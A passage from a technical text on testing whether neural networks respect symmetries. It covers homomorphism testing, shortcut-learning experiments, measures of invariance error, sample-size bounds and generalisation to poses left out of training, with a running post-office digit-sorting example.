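Equivariance also requires the matching transformations g′ on the output side to combine as the originals do, so that (gh)′ = g′h′. A function f between groups that respects composition in this way, with f(xy) = f(x)f(y), is called a homomorphism. Suppose a tester has a procedure that finds the matching reordering of a network's features for any reordering of ten objects. Ten objects have 3,628,800 orderings, so there are about 13 trillion pairs (g, h), far too many to check one by one.

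The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test, from Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, checks a random sample of pairs. The tester draws x and y independently and uniformly from a finite group, looks up f(x), f(y) and f(xy), and checks whether f(x)f(y) = f(xy). A true homomorphism never fails. Let ρ be the probability that a check fails, and let δ be the fraction of the group on which f differs from the nearest homomorphism. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves that

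ρ ≥ min(δ/2, 1/6)

If the fraction ρ of checks that fail is less than one in six, f agrees with some true homomorphism on all but at most 2ρ of the group. This is a strong conclusion from local checks, since one could imagine a function that passes most of them without being near any homomorphism.

The proof constructs the homomorphism φ by defining φ(x) as the most common value of f(xy)f(y)⁻¹ over all y. If f were exactly a homomorphism, this expression would equal f(x) for every y.

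1. *φ is close to f.* Wherever f(x) differs from φ(x), at least half the votes go against f(x). Each such vote is a failed check, so this can happen on at most 2ρ of the group.
2. *The votes are nearly unanimous.* For any x and two random voters y and z, two checks are enough to make their votes equal: f(y)f(y⁻¹z) = f(z) and f(xy)f(y⁻¹z) = f(xz). Each check fails with probability ρ, so two random votes agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ. The winner's share must be at least that large.
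3. *φ is a homomorphism.* Take any x and y and a random r. The equations φ(x) = f(xr)f(r)⁻¹, φ(y) = f(r)f(y⁻¹r)⁻¹ and φ(xy) = f(xr)f(y⁻¹r)⁻¹ each fail with probability at most 2ρ, which is less than a third. Some r therefore satisfies all three. Multiplying the first two and cancelling f(r) gives φ(x)φ(y) = φ(xy).

Ben Or, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to their Self-Convolutions*, give a sharper bound that holds for all finite groups, including those in which the order of composition matters. If ρ is below 2/9, then

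δ ≤ (3 − √(9 − 24ρ)) / 12

If f fails 1 percent of checks, it differs from some homomorphism on at most 0.34 percent of the group by the sharper bound, or 2 percent by Goldreich's simpler one. By the formula in *Stability of approximate group actions* (2020), 598 random checks give a 95 percent chance of catching any function that differs from every homomorphism on at least 1 percent of the group. The sharper bound reduces this to 101 checks, and neither number depends on the size of the group.

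The limit of 2/9 cannot be raised, as a counterexample from Ben Or and colleagues shows. It takes the numbers modulo 3^r under addition, divides each by three, and rounds to the nearest whole number, giving a number modulo 3^(r−1). This rule usually preserves addition, but 1 and 1 both map to 0 while their sum, 2, maps to 1. Exactly two checks in nine fail, yet every homomorphism between these groups agrees with the rule on only three inputs. With r = 10, a function can therefore pass 78 percent of random checks and match any given homomorphism on only three of 59,049 inputs. Mittal and Roy (2025), in *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing*, designed other tests for functions with low pass rates. For these groups, their test draws at least three elements, with unequal probabilities, and checks whether a single homomorphism fits f on all of them.

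Passing the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test doesn't show that f is close to the intended homomorphism, because the function that sends every element to the identity also passes every check. A homomorphism's values on the generators determine it, so the tester should compare those values with the intended ones. The tester should use the vote to find the values instead of reading them directly from f, since f may be wrong at exactly those points.

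This theorem has a simpler counterpart for invariance. Replacing every answer in an orbit with the most common one gives an invariant rule. If all turns are equally common, this rule differs from the network on at most the fraction of random pairs from the same orbit that disagree. If the most common answer has a share m, the rule changes 1 − m of the orbit's answers, and a random second answer differs from the first with probability at least 1 − m. In the example with 80 percent of orbits unanimous, 8.1 percent of random pairs disagree if each split involves two labels, and the nearest invariant rule differs from the network on 6.25 percent of inputs. The right labels are also an invariant rule, so the network must be wrong on at least 6.25 percent of inputs, which is the same as the label-free bound on the error.

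### When rival rules agree

If two rules give the same output on every admissible input, no test limited to those inputs can distinguish them. Even a tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers would choose the same inputs for both rules, get the same answers, and reach the same verdict. Networks A and B are in this situation if the scanner delivers only digits with clean margins. To tell them apart, someone has to widen the domain or look at the weights.

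Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, formalise the more common case, in which the rules agree only on the inputs that someone has examined. They start from a true labelling rule on a domain M and a smaller set T of examples from M. A false structure relative to T is a rule based on different criteria that labels everything in T correctly but mislabels something else in M. In their thought experiment, a person learns the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck comes with a small horizontal blue line. The word might mean "fire truck", "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or "line". Removing the line exposes all three false rules. Rotating it exposes only the "horizontal blue line" rule, and recolouring it exposes both rules that require blue.

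If the list of rival rules is finite and any two of them differ on some input, a tester can narrow the list using the network's outputs. The tester picks an input on which two remaining rules disagree, and the network's answer refutes at least one of them. Starting with m rules, the tester needs at most m − 1 such inputs to leave no more than one. This identifies the network's rule only if that rule was on the original list.

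An experiment by Thesing and colleagues shows how easily a list of possible heuristics can miss the one a network uses. They trained a network on 60 images of a white stripe on a black background to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones. They made every image with a horizontal stripe slightly darker and every image with a vertical stripe brighter by the same amount, a difference too small to see. The network labelled all 1,000 new images of this kind correctly, but it mislabelled all 1,000 images with the brightness difference reversed. A quarter turn makes a horizontal stripe vertical without changing the brightness, so turning the original kind of image produces the reversed kind. The network was therefore invariant to quarter turns, although a quarter turn should have changed its answer.

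The network had learned something close to the sum of the pixels, but not the exact sum. A rule that added up the pixels would score 100 percent on the original kind of image and 0 percent on the reversed kind, however small the difference in brightness. When Thesing and colleagues reduced that difference by about a third, the network scored 98.5 and 0.6 percent. They leave open what rule it had learned.

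Another of their experiments used two input numbers, with a label that depended only on the first. In some training sets, the second number was either 0 or 0.0001, depending on the label. Networks trained on these sets relied on the second number, whether they had 7 examples or 5,000, and failed when it was always 0. Without this clue, networks did not learn the true rule from 5,000 examples but learned it from 10,000.

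These experiments prove that false structures exist and that networks can learn them in training. Thesing and colleagues also quote a theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlacic: for certain classification tasks and data sets, some network that minimises the training error classifies every training and test example correctly but misclassifies inputs arbitrarily close to the training examples. A network of a different size would also classify inputs close to all the examples correctly. The theorem shows only that such tasks, data sets and networks exist, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training on ordinary data produces such a network.

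Thesing and colleagues go much further and conjecture that current training methods force classifiers to learn a false structure, one that is simpler than the true rule and unstable under small changes to the input. They say that mathematics alone can't prove this, because real training only approximates the minimum that theorems describe, and they compare the conjecture to a postulate in physics that gains support from experiments. They cite work in which changing one pixel, or adding a nearly invisible pattern, changes a network's label. Such results refute the idea that these networks use the same rule as a human, but they don't identify the rule the networks do use. In both of their own experiments, Thesing and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves, and the network that had 10,000 examples and no leak learned the true rule. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that training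 forces networks to learn a false one.

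## Measuring how far outputs change under the symmetry

Invariance error is the average or maximum change in a network's output across an orbit. Measuring it takes four steps and needs no labels.

1. Draw inputs at random from the domain on the claim sheet, leaving out everything the network trained on.
2. Apply every transformation to each input if the group is small, or a random sample of transformations if it is large.
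3. Run the network on all the versions and compare the outputs. If the output should change with the input, undo the matching change first. For example, turn a predicted outline back upright before comparing it.
4. Compute one number per orbit, then report the mean of these numbers, the largest, and their spread (the median and the 99th percentile, say).

For quarter turns, the second step is to run the network on all four rotations. There are infinitely many three-dimensional rotations, but Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations per molecule were enough for a stable estimate. A small sample understates the variance because the sampled outputs lie closer to their own average than to the true average. Multiplying the variance of N sampled outputs by N/(N − 1) corrects this. For five rotations, the correction increases the variance by 25%.

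The comparison should cover every pair of versions, not only each version against the upright one. Suppose a digit's probability is 0.950 upright, 0.965 after a quarter turn and 0.935 after a half turn. Both turned copies' probabilities are within 0.015 of the upright one's, but they are 0.03 apart, which exceeds the post office's tolerance of 0.02.

### Comparing two outputs

The simplest measure is label disagreement, the fraction of pairs x and gx for which the highest-scoring class differs. It doesn't capture changes in confidence that leave the highest-scoring class the same.

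The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities. If the network gives class i a probability pᵢ for x and qᵢ for gx, then

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two lists are the same and has no upper limit. It also depends on which list comes first. When the digit 1 from earlier was turned upside down, the network's confidence fell from 99.9 to 52 percent, which gives a divergence of 0.64 in one direction and 2.63 in the other. A tester should therefore state the direction or average the two values.

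The third measure uses the logits:

L(x, gx) = ½ Σ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(gx))²

The three measures can disagree completely, as these invented pairs of two-class outputs show.

| Logits before and after the turn | Label changes | KL divergence | Logit measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) and (4.1, 4.0) | No | 0.64 | 14 |
| (9, 2) and (14, 7) | No | 0 | 25 |
| (12, 0) and (30, 0) | No | 0.0001 | 162 |
| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | Yes | 0.005 | 0.01 |

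In the second row, the turn adds 5 to both logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same even though the measured logit error is large. A tester who cares only about probabilities can subtract each list's average from its logits before comparing the lists.

The third row shows saturation. The probabilities in both outputs are so close to 1 and 0 that a large change in the logits barely moves them. The asymmetry remains, and it can affect the probabilities when an input is less clear. In the last row, a negligible change flips the label because the top two classes were already nearly tied.

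The logit measure also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies the measure by 100 without changing any predicted label, so a value of 25 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the network's logits usually are.

Because of the factor of ½, the average of L equals the variance of the logits around their orbit average when both members of each pair are drawn at random from the same orbit. This variance also gives the part of the squared error due to asymmetry. Shen and colleagues extend the idea to other convex losses, including cross-entropy, which most classifiers train on. They define the loss due to asymmetry as the network's loss minus the loss of its orbit average. This difference is never negative, and they divide it by the total loss.

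That percentage can rise even when the asymmetry isn't growing. In one of their force-prediction models, it fell to 0.1 percent early in training and later rose to 0.3 percent, only because the asymmetry had levelled off while the rest of the error kept shrinking. When they trained on just 500 or 5,000 molecules, though, the asymmetry itself grew as training went on, so a measurement on an early version of a network may not hold for the final one.

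### Small continuous transformations

When a transformation can be as small as one likes, a tester can ask how fast the output changes as it begins. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, do this for shifts, rotations and shears of images. Let g_t be a rotation by the angle t. For an output that should be invariant, the Lie derivative is the slope

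ℒf(x) = d/dt f(g_t x) at t = 0

For an output that should turn with the image, they turn it back by t before taking the slope. The local equivariance error (LEE) squares the slopes, adds them up over the K outputs, divides by K and averages over images:

LEE = mean over x of ‖ℒf(x)‖² / K

The software that trains networks can compute these slopes automatically. The result depends on the unit (changing from degrees to radians multiplies it by about 3,280), so a rotation score and a shift score are not directly comparable.

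If the slope is zero at every image, the network is exactly invariant to all rotations, because its output never changes along the orbit. A small slope at the sampled images proves much less, which is why Gruver and colleagues call the measure a proxy. The output may be flat near the upright position and drop sharply at 25 degrees. Small slopes can also add up. For example, a probability that falls by 0.002 per degree loses 0.18 over a quarter turn.

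The measure also can't test a symmetry that has no small version, such as a reflection or a reordering. Network A is exactly invariant to quarter turns, but its score can still change under a 10-degree turn, so it may have a large Lie derivative without violating the post office's claim.

The Lie derivative detects an error that whole-pixel shifts miss. Networks apply an activation function separately to each pixel of their internal images, for instance replacing negative values with zero. If the input moves by a whole pixel, the results move with it. A half-pixel shift, however, requires values between the pixels, and the activation function creates detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent. This detail appears on the grid as a coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing, and that pattern doesn't move correctly with the image. Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main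 way image networks lose continuous symmetries.

A study of 410 trained image classifiers found that networks with higher test accuracy had much lower shift error, meaning their outputs changed less when the input image was shifted. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no lower shift error than vision transformers, which lack the same kind of built-in shift symmetry. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than an architectural fix for aliasing did.

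Saturation may explain part of the link with accuracy, because the outputs in these measurements were softmax probabilities. If accurate networks are also more confident, their probabilities will have smaller slopes even if their logits change just as much. Gruver and colleagues saw similar trends with two other measures, using shifts of up to 10 pixels, but one of those measures, agreement between predicted labels, isn't independent of accuracy.

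### From digits to clothing

In 2023, Moskalev and colleagues applied several measures to the same networks, and their study is still the most direct comparison of built-in and learned invariance on the running example. They trained 5-layer perceptrons (plain networks without convolutions) with 128 units per hidden layer and about 230,000 weights. The inputs were MNIST digits without the 9s, padded to 36 by 36 pixels, with 10,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. One set of networks had to recognize digits under the four quarter turns, and another under three sideways shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other.

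All the networks trained on randomly transformed digits. The first kind had nothing else to help it. The second had weight tying in its first layer, followed by pooling over the group. The third had a penalty for asymmetry added to its training loss:

total loss = classification loss + ν · (logit measure)

where ν sets the strength of the penalty.

They also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the network's answer. They turned the map for each rotated digit back upright and computed its cosine similarity with the original digit's map. The similarity is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives averages over four random seeds.

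| Group | Network | Accuracy | Logit measure | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rotations | Weight tying | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Four rotations | Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Four rotations | Invariance penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Three shifts | Weight tying | 96.6% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Three shifts | Augmentation only | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Three shifts | Invariance penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

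A logit measure of 98.6 over nine classes means that a typical logit changed by about 4.7 when the digit was rotated, yet the KL divergence was only moderate. Moskalev and colleagues strengthened the penalty until the similarity reached at least 0.95, so that value for the penalised networks isn't a finding. They found that the penalty reduced accuracy by 6.1 points for rotations and 3.1 for shifts.

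They concluded from the low similarity of 0.17 that augmentation had produced a separate set of features for each orientation. This is plausible, but saliency is only a proxy for computation, and their version is fragile because it drops every pixel with less than 90 percent of the strongest pixel's influence. If two distant pixels have influences of 1.00 and 0.89, only the first is kept. A slight change can reverse which one is kept, so that the maps before and after the change have no overlap.

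A high similarity can mislead too. If Network B's copies of its template were perfect, it would score 1.00 even though it has four separate detectors. Network C would also score 1.00, because each pixel's influence on the total ink is its own brightness, which turns with the image.

For the drift experiment, they blended the digits step by step into pictures of clothing:

(1 − β) · digits + β · clothing

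As β rose from 0, the KL divergence rose quickly for the augmented networks, even for slight blends, but stayed low for the weight-tied and penalised networks. The weight-tied networks also kept more of their accuracy than the augmented ones. The penalised networks did so for shifts but not for rotations.

Moskalev and colleagues interpret this as learned invariance breaking down on unfamiliar inputs. They don't test another possible explanation, saturation. The augmented networks' logits already disagreed on clean digits, where high confidence would have hidden most of the disagreement from the KL divergence. If blending lowered the confidence, the same disagreement would have shown up in the probabilities. The practical warning is the same either way, but if saturation is the explanation, the logit measure could have revealed the problem on clean digits. A tester can distinguish the two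 explanations by plotting the logit measure and the KL divergence against β.

Moskalev and colleagues found that the penalty also considerably reduced the largest factor by which a network can amplify a tiny change in its input. This held for both groups and for three versions of the penalty, all of which reduced accuracy. Their explanation is that it is easier to train a network to be less sensitive to every change in the input than to be insensitive to rotation alone.

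They support this with a proof for a linear network f(x) = Wx and a single transformation G. Let ε = x − Gx, the difference between the image and its turned copy. Training on the penalty alone changes the weights over time t as

W(t) = W(0) · exp(−εεᵀt)

The response to ε decays to zero, and the response to any change orthogonal to ε does not change. The largest factor by which W can magnify an input therefore cannot grow. This result is weaker than the claim about real networks because sensitivity to other changes can stay the same. It also leaves out the classification loss. The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from the experiment, where a lower maximum limits the response to every perturbation but does not show that each response fell.

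### Later evidence on learned invariance

Moskalev and colleagues studied perceptrons with 230,000 weights, which are tiny by current standards, and left other architectures and kinds of data to later work. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) set out to explain Moskalev and colleagues' results and reached a more favourable view of augmentation.

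A theorem shows that for linear networks trained with squared error on every transformed copy of the data, augmentation and weight tying have the same best solution. In a test with 1,000 digits in four orientations, the weights that should be equal in an invariant network converged to nearly equal values. The part of the weights that breaks the symmetry grew before it shrank, so stopping training early could have left the network less symmetric. The theorem doesn't cover networks with activation functions, or the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use.

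They also trained two-layer networks with activation functions and measured the invariance error on digits and on random noise. The error was smaller with 5,000 training images than with 1,000, and when the middle layer was narrow. It was not much higher on noise, which looks nothing like a digit, and they call the learned invariance fairly robust.

The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the drift experiment. Duan and Montúfar trained with squared error and compared the outputs directly, relative to their orbit average, so no softmax could hide an asymmetry on familiar inputs and reveal it on strange ones. Their networks were also shallower. They report the median error over images, which could stay the same even if the error grew very large on 40 percent of them.

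Results for larger networks are mixed. Gruver and colleagues found more asymmetry on test images than on training images, and still more on microscope pictures of tissue and photographs of retinas. The gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for vision transformers, so building in part of the symmetry didn't prevent it. They also fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on digits rotated by arbitrary angles. It misclassified 1.14 percent of test digits, compared with 0.68 to 2.28 percent for six networks designed for rotation. This error rate is impressive, but it supports only a claim about the labels the network predicts.

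More training data generally lowers equivariance error. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), convolutional networks trained to sharpen coarse images of turbulent flow had lower equivariance error as the training set grew, even without augmentation. Turbulence contains similar swirls in many orientations, which partly substitutes for augmentation. The effect of more data was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall. *SEIS* (2026) reports that augmentation raised an invariance score for a network's deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41.

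The results of this later work vary enough with the measure, the loss and the data that a tester has to measure a particular network to tell whether it is invariant.

### How many clean orbits a claim needs

Suppose a fraction p of orbits break the tolerance. The chance that n independently drawn orbits all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all of them do pass, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

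(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Claim about the share of bad orbits | Clean orbits needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 (the post office) | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 |

One bad orbit in the sample raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. The post office could therefore accept a single failure if it tested about 4,700 orbits. It has to choose the number of orbits in advance, because a tester who keeps adding orbits until the bound is low enough will approve bad networks more than 5 percent of the time. The same happens if someone retrains the network after a failure and tests it again on the same sample.

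The draws must also be independent. Rotating 75 digits to four orientations gives 300 images but only 75 orbits, so finding no bad orbits bounds their share at about 4 percent. Digits from one writer also count as fewer independent draws than the number of digits. The standard MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so even finding no bad orbits in the whole set bounds their share only at about 3 in 10,000.

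The same formula applies to the largest change in the sample. If the largest change among 3,000 orbits is 0.015, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at most one orbit in 1,000 changes by more than that. The formula does not limit how large those rare changes are, so finding them takes a deliberate search. No sample size guarantees a limit on the average KL divergence without further assumptions, because one input in a billion could have an enormous value.

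These bounds apply only to the distribution the tester sampled, because p is the probability of drawing a bad orbit from that distribution. Suppose Network B fails whenever a speck of ink lands in a corner, and the scanner at one depot produces such a speck once in 10,000 scans. A sample of 300 orbits from this depot will contain no bad orbits 97 percent of the time. At another depot with dirty glass, one scan in five has such a speck, so B fails on 20 percent of the mail even though the bound was correct for the first depot.

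If every kind of input is at most c times as common in the new place as in the old one, the failure rate can rise at most c-fold. Here c is 2,000, which makes the bound useless. If the new place has inputs that never occurred in the old one, there is no bound.

### When the score misleads

An average can hide rare failures. In a sample of 10,000 orbits, the mean change is 0.001 if every orbit changes by 0.001. It is also 0.001 if 9,990 orbits don't change at all and the other ten go from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. If the network sorts mail, the second pattern sends some letters to the wrong town and the first does not.

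Averages can also mix very different conditions. Shen and colleagues measured a model that generates protein structures by gradually removing noise. After a million training steps, asymmetry accounted for 0.04 percent of the model's loss on pure noise but about 6 percent when most of the noise was gone. A tester should break the results down by any condition that might matter, such as pen, writer or scanner.

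Interpolation makes good networks appear to respect a symmetry less well than they do. Schlesinger and colleagues used 256 digits to test a layer designed for rotations. Its relative error was zero at 90 degrees and 13 percent at 114.6 degrees. Keeping only some of the output's pixels raised the error to 22 percent, and blurring the output before removing pixels reduced it to 15 percent.

Using only quarter turns avoids the blur, if the claim being tested allows it. Otherwise, a tester can rotate each image by the test angle and back, then measure how much the network's output differs between the original and this slightly blurred copy. Both images have the same orientation, so any difference must come from the blur. This gives only a rough estimate of how much of the measured error is an artefact, because two rotations blur an image more than one.

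A constant network gets a perfect score on every measure in this section. Being nearly constant also improves a network's score, even when the measure corrects for scale. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks on point clouds in the plane, using the Lie derivative measure divided by the size of the features.

| Network | Relative Lie derivative error |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.37 |
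| Trained without augmentation | 0.64 |
| Invariant or equivariant by design | 1.00 |

This order is wrong for two reasons. The untrained network's features were large but hardly changed with the input. The features of the network with built-in symmetry correctly rotated with the input, but the measure counted any change in them as error.

A baseline exposes constant outputs. Schlesinger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that each transformed input meets the wrong original, and the same idea gives a useful ratio for logits:

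R = mean of ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖² / mean of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

where x′ is an unrelated image from the test set. R is 0 for an invariant network and about 1 for a network to which a turned 7 looks no more like the original than a random digit does. Halving all the logits leaves it unchanged, so a network can't improve its score just by becoming less sensitive across the board. For a constant network, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined, which alerts the tester. Network C still gets a perfect 0, because its output varies with the amount of ink.

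## Testing transformations that the training data left out

A network trained on nine digits in four orientations can learn 36 separate rules, one for each digit in each orientation. If all 36 are accurate, its answers on ordinary test images will match those of a network with one rule per digit that works in any orientation. Leaving a combination out of training helps to tell the two networks apart. If the training data includes every digit upside down except the 5, the network can't learn a separate rule for upside-down 5s. If it still classifies them reliably, it must be using something it learned from other images.

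The network may have learned a general rule about rotating digits, or it may only be relying on a resemblance between upside-down 5s and 5s in some other orientation, which is a much weaker achievement. Most of the work in this kind of test goes into distinguishing these two explanations.

The post office's network trained on all four orientations of every digit, so the tester also has to train a new network in the same way on data that leaves some of them out. The result is therefore evidence about the training method more than about the network that sorts the mail. Training several networks from different random starting weights shows how much the result varies.

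### What to leave out

| Left out of training | Rival rule that should fail | Rival rule that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| One pose of one class | A separate rule for each class and pose | Matching the image to a nearby pose of the same class |
| Large transformations, for every class | A rule that covers only the trained range | A false invariance, such as total ink |
| Whole classes | A separate set of poses for each known class | The same answer to everything |
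| Cells of an operation table | A lookup table | A lookup table that also swaps the two inputs |

Leaving out a range of transformations is the natural design for shifts and rescalings, which have no upper limit. Santos-Escriche and colleagues used it for the Transformers that stayed roughly invariant beyond their training range. A failure on this test is hard to interpret, because digits tilted by at most 30 degrees don't show whether a half turn preserves the label, and a half turn makes a 6 in ordinary mail look like a 9. When only one class lacks a pose, the other classes provide evidence about whether that pose preserves the label.

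If the tester leaves whole classes out of the training data, the network has no correct label to give for them. The tester can then check only whether the network gives the same answer for every transformed version of an input, and a network that gives the same answer to every input would also pass.

Operation tables have several symmetries, which affect the choice of cells to leave out of training. Suppose a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 trains on a random 70 percent of the cells in the addition table. A lookup table that also uses a + b = b + a can fill in about 70 percent of the missing cells from their mirror images, so the tester should leave out both (a, b) and (b, a). Moving one unit from a to b also preserves the sum, and the orbit of a cell under this symmetry is all 113 cells with the same sum. The tester should not leave out a whole orbit, because the network would then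 never see that sum as a correct answer.

A tester can also leave out combinations of transformations, for example by training on rotated digits and enlarged digits but not on digits that are both. Success on each transformation alone is weak evidence that the network can handle the combination. On three-dimensional shapes, Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that their Transformer did worse on groups that combine shifts, rotations and rescalings than on the separate groups, even though its training included the combinations.

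### The missing upright 5

Perin and Deny made N copies of each MNIST digit, rotated by multiples of 360/N degrees, and left every upright image of one class, such as the 5, out of the training data. They used a random tenth of the remaining images as the ordinary test set. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers, a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and averaged the results over all ten choices of the left-out class.

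With eight orientations, accuracy on the ordinary test set was close to training accuracy, but accuracy on the missing upright pose was much lower for all three networks. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, so there was no sign of grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Accuracy on the missing pose improved with more orientations, and with enough of them the networks classified images in that pose correctly.

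The test's design may have lowered the scores. No upright image in the training set was a 5, so the rule "an upright digit is not a 5" fitted the data perfectly, and training lowered the score for 5 on every upright image. A tester can weaken this effect by leaving out a pose for only one writing style, such as the upside-down 7 with a crossbar on the post office's claim sheet. Other 7s then still appear upside down in training, but the network could match the left-out images to these similar ones.

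The ten classes also included both 6s and 9s, which look alike after a half turn. This resemblance affects only two of the ten left-out classes, so it can account for at most 20 percentage points of the average drop.

### Why the missing pose can get the wrong label

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of infinitely wide networks. If the starting weights are suitably scaled, the average prediction of such a network after training equals that of kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from the training labels and a score for how similar two inputs are. The architecture determines the score, and training doesn't change it.

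Consider two digits, one labelled +1 and the other −1, with N poses each. Arrange the 2N images in a circle so that the digits alternate, and suppose that the similarity of two images depends only on how many steps apart they are. The matrix of similarities K is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place.

The eigenvectors of a matrix are patterns that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues, λ. For a circulant matrix, the eigenvectors are waves around the circle. The slowest wave is constant, and the fastest alternates between +1 and −1 at every step, as the correct labels do.

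Now remove one image whose correct label is +1. Kernel regression fills in the missing label with the value that minimises yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the list of all 2N labels. Let t be the list of correct labels, and write the prediction as 1 − ε, so that y equals t except for an error of ε at the missing point. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the missing label is zero, which means that the entry of K⁻¹y at the missing point is zero. Therefore

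(K⁻¹t)₀ = ε · (K⁻¹)₀₀

where the subscript 0 marks the missing point. Since t is the fastest wave, K⁻¹ divides it by the corresponding eigenvalue λ_N, and the left side is 1/λ_N. The inverse of K is also circulant, so all its diagonal entries are equal, and each must equal the average of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues. This gives what Perin and Deny call the spectral error:

ε = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λ)

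The prediction has the right sign if ε is less than 1.

With two poses per digit, K has four rows. If the first row is (1, a, b, a), then a is the similarity of the missing image to each image of the other digit, and b is its similarity to the other pose of its own digit. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice), and 1 − 2a + b, which belongs to the highest-frequency wave.

For the row (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), the eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their inverses are about 0.45, 1.25, 1.25 and 5, with a mean of 1.99, so the error is 5/1.99 ≈ 2.51. The table compares this with two other cases.

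| First row of K | Eigenvalues, slowest wave to fastest | Error | Prediction (correct answer: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5) | 2.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| (1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4) | 2.8, 0, 0, 1.2 | 0 | +1 |

In the top row, the image left out of training is more similar to the other digit than to its own digit in another pose, and the prediction has the wrong sign. In the middle row, the image is more similar to its own digit, and the prediction has the right sign. The bottom row describes an architecture with the symmetry built in, which treats two poses of a digit as identical. Two eigenvalues fall to zero, so the mean of the inverse eigenvalues grows without limit and the error vanishes.

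Perin and Deny show that a convolutional network can generalise to shifts missing from its training data if it averages its features over all positions before classifying. The network didn't generalise well to those shifts when it had a fully connected last layer instead.

Because real digits don't alternate evenly around a circle, Perin and Deny averaged the table of similarities to make it circulant before applying the formula to pairs of MNIST digits. They say this step has no justification in advance. The errors the formula predicted still tracked those of exact kernel regression for perceptrons, and roughly tracked those of trained networks of ordinary width. With 13 examples per class instead of one, the formula no longer predicted the size of the error well, but it still indicated which datasets would be harder.

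For perceptrons, the error was smaller when the average images of the two digits were further apart and when the rotated copies of a digit were closer together. A round 0 barely changes when rotated, so it is easy to classify in a pose that was left out of training. A test that leaves out a pose of only the 0 will therefore make the network look better at generalizing than it is.

When the missing transformation was a rotation, the formula worked badly for convolutional networks that average over positions. Their errors were remarkably low, but not zero, even though their design has no rotation symmetry. Perin and Deny suspect that these networks pick up local structure that rotation preserves.

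Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. Their theory supports this for networks with a fixed similarity score, and the small networks in their digit experiments behaved consistently with it. But networks of finite width can change how they compare inputs during training, and Perin and Deny accept that some of them might learn symmetries this way. They also note that some methods that train on pairs of transformed images generalize rotations to new classes of object to some extent. Their result is strong evidence against assuming that a classifier will recognize an object in a pose left out of training, but weaker evidence that it never can.

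### Varying the gap

A fixed similarity score can pass the test without any general rule about rotation if the poses are close enough together. Perin and Deny demonstrate this with points on two circles. In a simple version of their example, the similarity of two images of the same digit at an angle φ apart is e^(cos φ − 1), and images of different digits get half that value. Each digit's poses lie midway between those of the other. The formula for the spectral error then gives:

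| Poses per digit | Gap between poses | Error | Prediction (correct answer: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1.22 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 90° | 0.69 | +0.31 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.04 | +0.96 |

Every row uses the same similarity rule and differs only in the distance to the nearest training pose, so that distance alone determines whether the answer is wrong or almost perfect.

A single success on a missing pose proves little. A stronger test is to repeat the experiment with gaps of several sizes and plot accuracy against the distance to the nearest training pose of the same class. If the network has a general rule for rotation, the curve should be roughly flat. If it relies on neighbouring poses, accuracy should fall as the gap widens, as it did in Perin and Deny's experiments.

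Changing the number of poses also changes the size of the training set, since 16 poses provide twice as many images as eight. Removing a wider and wider arc of poses from one class, while keeping all the poses of the others, largely avoids this problem. A method with no rotation rule, such as giving each image the label of the most similar training image, is a useful baseline on the same split. If the baseline classifies images in the missing poses as accurately as the network does, the network's success is not evidence that it learned a general rule.

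The post office uses only quarter turns, so its smallest possible gap is 90 degrees. Success at that gap would be more impressive than success at 10 degrees, but the tester should still compare the network with the simple method.

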